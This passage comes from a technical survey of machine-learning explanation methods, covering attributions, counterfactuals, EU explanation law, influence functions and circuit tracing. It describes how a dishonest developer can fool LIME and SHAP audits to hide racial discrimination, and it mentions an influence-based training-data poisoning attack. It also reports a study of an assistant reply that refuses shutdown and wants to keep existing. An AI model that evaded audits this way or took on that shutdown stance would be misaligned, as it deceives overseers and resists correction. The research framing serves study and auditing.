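As α goes from 0 to 1, the image fades in from black. The program records the slope for pixel i at each point, then averages the slopes and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel's value. In the flat-slope example with a baseline of 0, half the path has slope 1 and half has slope 0, so the feature gets a credit of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise in the output. A computer replaces the integral with a sum, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites the inventors' finding that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

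Like Shapley values, the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. They are also just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. For example, a model that multiplies two numbers outputs 6 for the input (2, 3). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 3. With the baseline (1, 0), which also gives an output of 0, the first feature gets 1.5 and the second 4.5. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero because it is the same as the baseline, so a dark object may get no credit for its label.

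The original case for integrated gradients was partly that it alone met a list of reasonable requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples to this claim, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired it with different lists. These proofs show that anyone who accepts the requirements has to use the formula, but they don't show that the formula measures what a user wants to know.

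The inventors also acknowledged that the method leaves out interactions between features. Any method that gives one number per feature has this problem. In the product example, neither number has any effect without the other, but the attribution of 3 each would look the same if the model added two separate effects. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that a fact-checking verdict may depend on a name in the claim matching the same name in the evidence. Some newer methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases, which gives the reader much more to look through.

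### Random weights and models built to deceive

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, which are pictures of the attributions for each pixel. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and redrew the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

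Maps of the plain gradient changed, as they should, when the network's upper layers were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network, barely changed even after most of those layers were random. Integrated gradients still visibly showed the outline of the object, largely because the formula multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which carries the image's own outlines into the map. Some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. A map that outlines the object may therefore reflect the photograph rather than anything the network learned.

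Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld objected in 2021 that part of the result may come from the choice of task. When the object fills the middle of the picture, a trained and an untrained network may both respond most to the same pixels, so similar maps don't prove that the method is bad. The check can show that a method isn't explaining what the network learned, but it can't show that a method is correct.

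LIME and SHAP both run the model on records with some values replaced, and such records often look unlike any real person's. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones and combined it with two classifiers. In one example, which used the COMPAS dataset about defendants and reoffending, the system decided entirely by race when the detector recognised a real defendant, and by a harmless feature unrelated to race when it recognised an altered record.

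The system therefore discriminated against every real person it judged, while LIME attributed the decisions to the harmless feature. The attack worked less consistently against SHAP, especially when the developer used two harmless features. An auditor who accepts a company's LIME charts has little protection against this attack, but one who controls how the altered records are made could make them more realistic, and so harder for the detector to distinguish from real records.

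### Disagreement, and shortcuts nobody suspects

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output, even when the model was not built to mislead them. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on tables, text and images. The methods frequently disagreed about which features mattered most, how to rank them and whether each raised or lowered the output. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had run into such disagreements at work and had no principled way to settle them, so some used the method they knew best.

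Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the model that multiplies its two features, here 2 and 3, the gradient gives them scores of 3 and 2, while integrated gradients gives each a score of 3. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in each feature, and integrated gradients divides the output's distance from zero between the features. The danger is that someone can pick the method that gives the explanation they want.

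Finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons to use attributions, and LIME's best-known demonstration is an example. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

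Snow is easy to see and name, and nearly half the students had thought of it without help. Adebayo and colleagues tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added artificial signals to medical X-rays and photographs of dogs, and confirmed that the models they trained relied on them. Some signals were visible, such as a small text tag, and one was a slight blur of the background. Attribution maps could reveal a visible tag to someone who knew to look for it. They helped little when the person did not know what the signal was, particularly when it was the blur, because a map that highlights the background does not show which feature of the background matters. Maps of models trained without the added signals also sometimes suggested a shortcut that those models did not use.

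A radiologist who already suspects that the model relies on the equipment mark may therefore learn something from a map, but could test this more directly by covering the mark and running the model again. Someone with no suspicions is much less likely to form one from the map.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that better engineering cannot remove such failures from a large class of methods.

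Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that sums separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their advocates usually present these as strengths. LIME and the plain gradient are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them.

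The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary within some range around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must include models that behave in any chosen way within that range and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet this second condition.

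Two models that use a single feature illustrate the main idea. The feature's baseline is 0 and the applicant's value is 1. The first model's output equals the feature. The second model's output climbs three times as fast, reaches 1.5 when the feature is 0.5, and then falls back to 1. A complete method has to give the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases, because both outputs went from 0 to 1. But raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 increases the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.9. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some model in the family has both.

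Now suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution whether the output would rise or fall. Call the user's worst-case chance of being right about a model that rises the specificity, and about one that falls the sensitivity. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "falls" gives 0 and 1. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than guessing. The same limit applies to the question of whether the output depends on the feature at all. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect nearby. People do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on overall survival.

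The theorem covers only the worst case, but two further results suggest that attributions often do no better on the models people actually train. In a family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the slope at the input for at least a quarter of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and measured each feature's true effect by moving it up and down by 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On the five tabular datasets, the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, no method did much better than guessing, but the features were single pixels, which few people would ask about one at a time.

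The theorem still allows reliable answers in some cases. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly, and for a small enough change, the plain gradient is reliable. A user can also skip the attribution, change the feature and run the model again. If the output can't change faster than its input, five runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether a 5% change in one feature moves the output by more than 1%. Testing ten features changed together takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct testing therefore works best for a specific question about a few features. Counterfactual explanations are similar, since they report a change that would have altered the output.

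Correlated features lead to impossibility results of a different kind. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes crediting groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, concerns rankings of features. If two features carry nearly the same information, training may produce one accurate model that relies mostly on the first and another that relies mostly on the second. A ranking that puts one feature above the other and stays the same after retraining must then be wrong about one of the models. A bank that retrains its model every month could give similar applicants different main reasons for the same decision.

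### Measures of faithfulness that conflict

One response to all this is to measure how faithful each explanation is and keep the best. The measures generally work by changing the input and watching the model's score for its original answer. Three common ones are:

- Infidelity compares the change in score that the attributions predict with the change that occurs, and averages the squared error over many alterations. Lower is better.
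- Sufficiency keeps only the most important features and records how far the score drops. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes the most important features and records how far the score drops. Higher is better.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a model with four features for which these measures give conflicting verdicts. Its score for the full input is 20. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations of this output differ in which two features they rank highest:

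| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves a score of 1, so they are almost useless on their own. The model behaves normally, in that its score never falls when a feature is added. The measures conflict because "these features mattered" can mean either that the output would be worse without them or that they are enough to produce it.

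Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no measure is correct in general and that the choice must depend on the explanation's purpose. They apply this to loan refusals in the United States, where lenders must give the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, comparing the applicant with a reference profile, which in their illustration was at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the line between approval and refusal, because the reasons should explain why the applicant fell short of approval, and most approved applicants don't resemble the bank's ideal customer.

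Credit is harder to assign when features interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give each of the two interacting features 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either interacting feature would remove all 4 points, and if the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice.

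Measures that delete features also create inputs unlike the training data. When a sentence loses half its words, a drop in the score may reflect the damage to the sentence more than the importance of the words. Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this by removing the supposedly important pixels from all the training images and training a new network. Several popular methods were no better at finding important pixels than random selection. But the new network may have learned to use whatever pixels were left, so the test partly measures the data rather than the original model.

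### Attributions as hypotheses

An attribution that can't be trusted as an answer can still help in choosing what to test. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this idea. In their setting, a language model runs explanation tools such as SHAP on another model and writes up the results for the user, and it may present unreliable numbers with confidence.

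The system treats the write-up as a draft and breaks it into separate claims. It then finds claims that rest only on SHAP or on the language model's general knowledge, and tests each with up to three experiments on the model being explained. Suppose one claim is that a game-playing program made a stone pickaxe to mine iron. The system can remove the iron from the scene and run the program again. If the program still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails and the system removes or rewrites it. It keeps claims that pass and drops or hedges any it can't settle.

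Kim and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a survival game, on programs they had trained to have different habits, such as hoarding items or avoiding fights. For each of 41 questions, a separate language model read the explanation and used it to make five predictions about what the program would do in altered scenes. The researchers then ran the program to check the predictions. With the system's testing stage, 46% were correct, compared with 17% without it, although the explanations were just as fluent. The best of the other approaches, a dashboard of raw tool outputs, reached 20%. Asking the model that wrote the explanation to reflect on its draft and revise it gave 18%, so rewriting alone doesn't account for the gain.

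More than half the predictions still failed. The evaluator derives its predictions from the explanation, so an explanation that claims little may get easier tests. It also alters scenes with the tool the system uses to check its claims, so the score may favour claims that tool can test. Kim and colleagues did not compare their system with one that made as many extra runs without choosing them to test particular claims, and no human readers took part.

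They also ran the system on three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 70%, while a language model with no access to the explained model's behaviour scored 74%. Both models had learned, for example, that high glucose goes with diabetes. When the researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models, the language model's score fell, while the tested explanations still scored 71%. An explanation can therefore predict a model's behaviour well just because the model behaves as people expect, which doesn't help find the cases where it behaves differently.

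Testing each claim used about 39,000 tokens per question, compared with about 15,000 without testing. It also requires permission to run the model freely and a sensible way to edit the input, which is easier to find for a game or a loan form than for a photograph.

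## Finding what would have changed the output

Kim and colleagues' system checks a claim by changing the input and running the model again. A program can also search for a small change that alters the output and report it as a counterfactual explanation. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant. It might have approved her if she had owed less. It might also have approved her if the bank had trained it on other customers' records, because the training records determine its weights.

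Training-data attribution is the search for the training examples behind an output. Checking a claim about the training data requires training the model again, while checking a counterfactual explanation needs only one run of the model on the altered application.

### Searching for the nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving counterfactual explanations to everyone affected by an automated decision. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have accepted her with £45,000. To find such a change, a program keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for the altered input x′ that solves

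min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises outputs that miss y′, and the second penalises moving far from x. The program raises λ in stages until the output is close enough to y′.

An invented lender calculates a score of 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt, with both in thousands, and approves anyone who scores zero or above. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 40 scores 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4, so the lender refuses her. Suppose the program measures distance by adding up the changes in thousands. With λ at 100, the best solution lowers her debt by 6, which still leaves her score at −0.1. With λ at 1,000, it lowers her debt by 7.8, and as λ grows further the answer approaches 8.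 Other changes also work:

| Change | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | −0.4 |
| 8 less debt | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 more income | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 more income and 4 less debt | 45 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 more income and 10 more debt | 50 | 50 | −0.5 |

The three changes that bring the score to zero are all true explanations of the refusal. Which one the program reports depends on how it measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend

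d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for feature k and the middle value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people differ widely on that feature. If the deviation is 20 for income and 10 for debt, 10 more income has a distance of 0.5 and 8 less debt has a distance of 0.8, so the program now reports income. If it squares the changes in thousands before adding them up, the nearest solution is a mixture of about 3.9 more income and 4.9 less debt. Wachter and colleagues prefer unsquared distances because they tend to change only a few features, which makes the explanation easier to understand.

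They also suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, since the nearest one isn't always the most useful. The lender has some discretion over which ones to give, so it could truthfully tell every applicant to earn more and never mention debt, for example if it didn't want customers to check its records of their debts.

### Changes that people cannot make

Recourse is a person's ability to get a different decision by changing something about their situation. A counterfactual explanation can be true of the model without offering any recourse. For example, a pensioner on a fixed income can't act on the advice to earn 10 more.

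Wachter and colleagues ran into worse cases with a small network they trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. The dataset coded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but their first search, which used plain squared distances, produced race values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. Switching to the weighted distance above fixed the grades. The search then found that one Black student would have had an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white.

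Nobody could act on an explanation that changes the student's race, but it shows that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores race, because the nearest change that alters the prediction may involve only the exam score even in a model that uses race. Wachter and colleagues think large statistical comparisons are better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

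The smallest change that gives a photograph a different label is often too slight for a person to notice. The altered picture has nearly the same pixel values as the original but isn't quite like any real photograph. A counterfactual therefore has to describe a case that could occur and is close to the original.

Changing one feature can change others. Suppose the applicant borrows 10 for a car so that she can take a job that pays 10 more. Her income is now 50, the level given in the explanation, but her debt is also 50, so her score has fallen from −0.4 to −0.5. The explanation was correct about the model, but it applied only if her debt stayed the same.

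Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat the features as independent. One use of a counterfactual is to find mistakes in the data, and a mistake in the debt record doesn't affect income. If the applicant's real debt is 32, she can see from the explanation that correcting the record would reverse the decision. They also argue that lenders would struggle to work out accurately how all the features affect one another and to explain this to customers. These arguments are a good defence of the method for contesting a decision, but a weaker one for helping people decide what to do next.

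Advice about the future has two further problems. The bank may retrain its model before the applicant has paid off her debt, and the new model may require more. An action can also change a score without changing the outcome the score is meant to predict. In another experiment, Wachter and colleagues' program calculated the insulin level at which a diabetes model would have given a patient a score of 0.51. Bringing the patient's insulin to that level would not necessarily change her risk of diabetes.

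### What EU law requires

Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactual explanations with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in mind. They wanted an explanation to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one later. A counterfactual can do all three without disclosing how the model works, which a company may regard as a trade secret and most customers couldn't follow. A court can verify the counterfactual by running the model on the altered record.

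In 2017, some scholars believed that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation, because the word appears only in a non-binding recital. The Court of Justice of the EU reached a different conclusion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk.

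The customer asked how the agency had assessed her. The agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. The Vienna court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was wrong, since the actual assessment had led to a refusal. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation was unfaithful. A court-appointed expert thought the agency should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value.

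On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Even if the system is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible.

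The judgment also allows counterfactual explanations, although it doesn't require them. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. A single counterfactual might still fall short. If the invented lender tells the applicant only that 8 less debt would have been enough, she doesn't learn that it also used her income. A short list of the data used, with several counterfactuals, would come closer to what the Court of Justice of the EU described.

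Trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. A company that wants to withhold information has to show that information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in that case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can require the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides this right. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing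 federation Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. An amending law came into force six days earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems (Council of the EU, 2026). For credit scoring and similar uses, those sections will now apply from 2 December 2027.

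Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date appears not to have changed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. The GDPR right is already in force and does not depend on that classification.

### Changing the training data instead

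None of these laws entitles the applicant to know which past customers' records led the model to refuse her. The bank could find out by retraining the model without each record in turn. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this as the principled approach, but one that usually takes too much computation to carry out. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Frank Hampel developed them in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

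The calculation starts by imagining that one training example, z, counts very slightly more than before. Training sets the weights θ to minimise the average loss, L, a measure of error. Giving z more weight moves the minimum slightly, which in turn changes any output f that depends on the weights. The influence of z on f is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).

∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, and ∇f(θ) measures how the output responds to each weight. The Hessian, H, measures how the average loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the effect in directions where moving the weights would greatly increase the loss on the rest of the data. With N examples, removing z changes the output by about −I(z)/N.

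Suppose a model has one weight and always predicts the average of its training examples, which are 2, 4 and 9, so its output is 5. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the example 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and H is 1, so the influence is 4. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will lower the output by 4/3, to about 3.67, but the output actually falls to 3, the average of 2 and 4. The estimate is poor because removing one example out of three is a large change. With 1,000 examples and the same average, the formula predicts a drop of 4/1,000, close to the true drop of 4/999.

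Neural networks have many more examples but break the formula's other assumptions. Many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. In either case, H may have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. H is also enormous, with one row and one column for every weight.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues dealt with both problems. They replaced H with G + λI, where G is a version of the Hessian with no negative curvature, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. Adding λI guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. They then approximated G using EK-FAC. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of G has a trillion entries. EK-FAC ignores interactions between weights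 in different layers and builds each layer's part from two tables of a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the size of the result in each direction.

The replacement also changes what the formula estimates. It now estimates how the weights would move from where training stopped if z counted slightly more, with a penalty for changing the weights or the model's other outputs. Grosse and colleagues checked that their approximation estimates this narrower quantity well, but they did not test how well it matches what real training would do.

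### What influential examples look like

EK-FAC made it possible to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest network studied before had 300 million. For one query, Grosse and colleagues used a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it wants to continue existing. For an 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or nothing to do with its meaning, including one about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution.

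The most influential passages for the largest model shared few words with the reply but were closer in meaning. The first was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal talks to a crew about to leave it behind, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues found a similar shift towards more abstract connections in mathematics, programming and text in other languages. Influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs don't come from memorising a few of them. Grosse and colleagues concluded that this role-playing results from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning.

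Another limitation of the method was that it assigned a passage significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Reversing the order reduced the influence almost to zero, even though a reader would learn the same fact either way.

The conclusion about imitation needs some caution. The shutdown reply came from an assistant with further training, but Grosse and colleagues calculated the influences on a model without that training. They could search only a fraction of the training text and included only some of the model's weights in the calculation. People also had to recognise what the most influential passages had in common, and a theme as broad as wanting to survive fits a lot of fiction.

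### Testing the estimates by retraining

Later work has been less encouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty over whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition itself, since a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. It also describes an attack that uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples. The attack reliably changed the behaviour of vision models but had much less effect on language models.

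In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without any sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern, such as "The boy hurt himself". The larger models' accuracy fell to chance or below on three of the four patterns, so they needed the missing sentences to learn those patterns. The researchers then checked whether influence functions would pick out such sentences for the model trained on all the data.

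For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern. For "himself" and similar words, the best figure with the most training data was 30%, while BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100%. BM25 did no better than the best influence method on the other patterns. The influence methods were also tested under favourable conditions, because the researchers ranked examples by how much more they influenced a correct sentence than an incorrect one. For two of the patterns, influence on the correct sentence alone wasn't enough, and someone investigating an unexplained output may not have both a correct and an incorrect version to compare.

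Facts were harder still, with at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioning both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. In the models trained on Wikipedia, one influence method mostly returned sentences that mentioned only one part. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers think ranked highly because how they scaled the scores gives extra weight to a single mention in a very short text.

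A low percentage doesn't always mean the method failed. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself" but may still help a model learn to match the pronoun to the boy, and most of the other highly ranked sentences for grammar were related in a similar way. Retraining showed that the models needed the removed sentences as a group, but not which individual sentences mattered or whether these related ones helped. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model only once, although influence estimates are sensitive to the randomness of training.

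Removing one example is a questionable standard. If a thousand documents state that Paris is the capital of France, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from them. The effect of one document can also be smaller than the difference between two training runs on identical data.

Researchers have recently tried to improve the calculation. Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent of three approximations, and that comparing gradients without correcting for curvature was the worst. MAGIC, a method from 2025, traces an example's effect through the steps of training instead of relying only on the final weights. Sindlinger and colleagues think such methods could come closer to the result of real retraining, but left them out of their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries. Kowal and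 colleagues (2026) instead changed what the calculation explains, and found that measuring influence on a specific concept, rather than on the model's overall loss, led more directly to the training examples behind a trait.

The choice of method matters if people use these scores to decide whom to pay for training data or whose data to remove. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method that supports their claim about whose data influenced a model, even after other methods gave negative results. The data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study faced a similar problem with LIME and SHAP, but they could change the input and run the model again. A writer who disputes a low influence score for a large language model has no comparable test unless the developer agrees to retrain the model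 without the writer's work.

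## Reading the computation inside the network

A developer can examine what a model computes for a given input without retraining the model, but someone has to work out what the activations represent. The most limited methods test whether one chosen concept affects the output. Others trace a series of steps from input to output, or translate an activation into English.

### Directions that represent concepts

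If a layer has 1,000 activations, each input corresponds to a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. The points for inputs that share a concept often lie in a similar direction from the other points. Been Kim and colleagues (2018) used this in a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

To test whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher first runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network. The researcher then fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets by their activations at one layer. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points towards the striped side.

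So far this is an ordinary probe, and a probe can find information that the network never uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, still consider it an important question what one can conclude from the presence of information in a network. TCAV therefore also measures the concept's effect on the output:

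S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.

Here a(x) is the list of activations for photograph x, and h is the part of the network that turns those activations into a score for "zebra". A positive S means a small step of the activations in the direction of stripes would raise the zebra score. For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and the slopes of the zebra score are 0.5 and −0.1, then S is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive, so 80 positive results out of 100 give a TCAV score of 0.8.

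Any two sets of photographs will produce a vector, even if they have nothing to do with a concept. The method therefore repeats the calculation with different random photographs and rejects a concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

The score uses only the sign of each effect, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. The vector also depends on the examples, so if most of the striped photographs show grass, it will partly represent grass. TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of, so it doesn't help find a shortcut that nobody suspects.

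### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people had not thought of. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and, like AlphaGo, combines a network with a search. They took positions where the search preferred one continuation to another and looked for a vector v, with few nonzero entries, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

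at each step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those along the worse one. Such a vector represents something that AlphaZero's better lines have more of, whether or not there is a word for it.

Many of these vectors would be useless to a chess player, so the researchers kept a vector only if a second network could learn its concept from example positions and the concept was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

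Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's continuations for those positions, and finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. The study resembled Biederman and Shiffrar's work with an expert chick sexer, but it taught with examples instead of instructions.

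Four players are too few to separate the effect of the teaching from the effects of practice or of differences in difficulty between the two sets of positions. The correct answer was whatever AlphaZero chose, so the players may partly have learned to predict its style. That style is worth learning because AlphaZero plays better than any person, but programs like it have weaknesses, as attacks on Go programs have shown.

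### Tracing steps with a replacement model

A concept vector can show that stripes matter to the output, but not how the network detects them or uses that information. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a way to trace these steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

Single units, or neurons, are a poor starting point because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This probably happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the layers that process each token separately, by minimising

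Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · P.

In this formula, y is the output of one of the original layers and ŷ is the second network's imitation of it. P is a penalty that grows with the number and strength of the active units in the second network, and λ sets its weight. The penalty leaves only about a hundred units active per token, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or numbers that end in 6. The researchers call the units features, although they are inside the network rather than parts of the input.

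Substituting these internal features for the original neurons produces a replacement model that only roughly approximates the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers excluded the easiest ones. When they study a particular prompt, they add a correction for each error and copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. The replacement's output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt, but the two models may still reach it in different ways.

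The attribution graph is a diagram of what happens in this corrected model. Its points are the prompt's tokens, the active internal features, the corrections and the possible outputs. A line from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = a · w,

where a is how active s is and w is how strongly s affects t. Adding up the lines that lead to a feature gives its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so a program removes the points that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the points, which account for about 80% of the behaviour the full graph explained. People then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones together.

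### From Dallas to Austin and Sacramento

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled its capital, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

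The graph showed two paths from Dallas to Austin. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other path was more direct. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that was not a capital.

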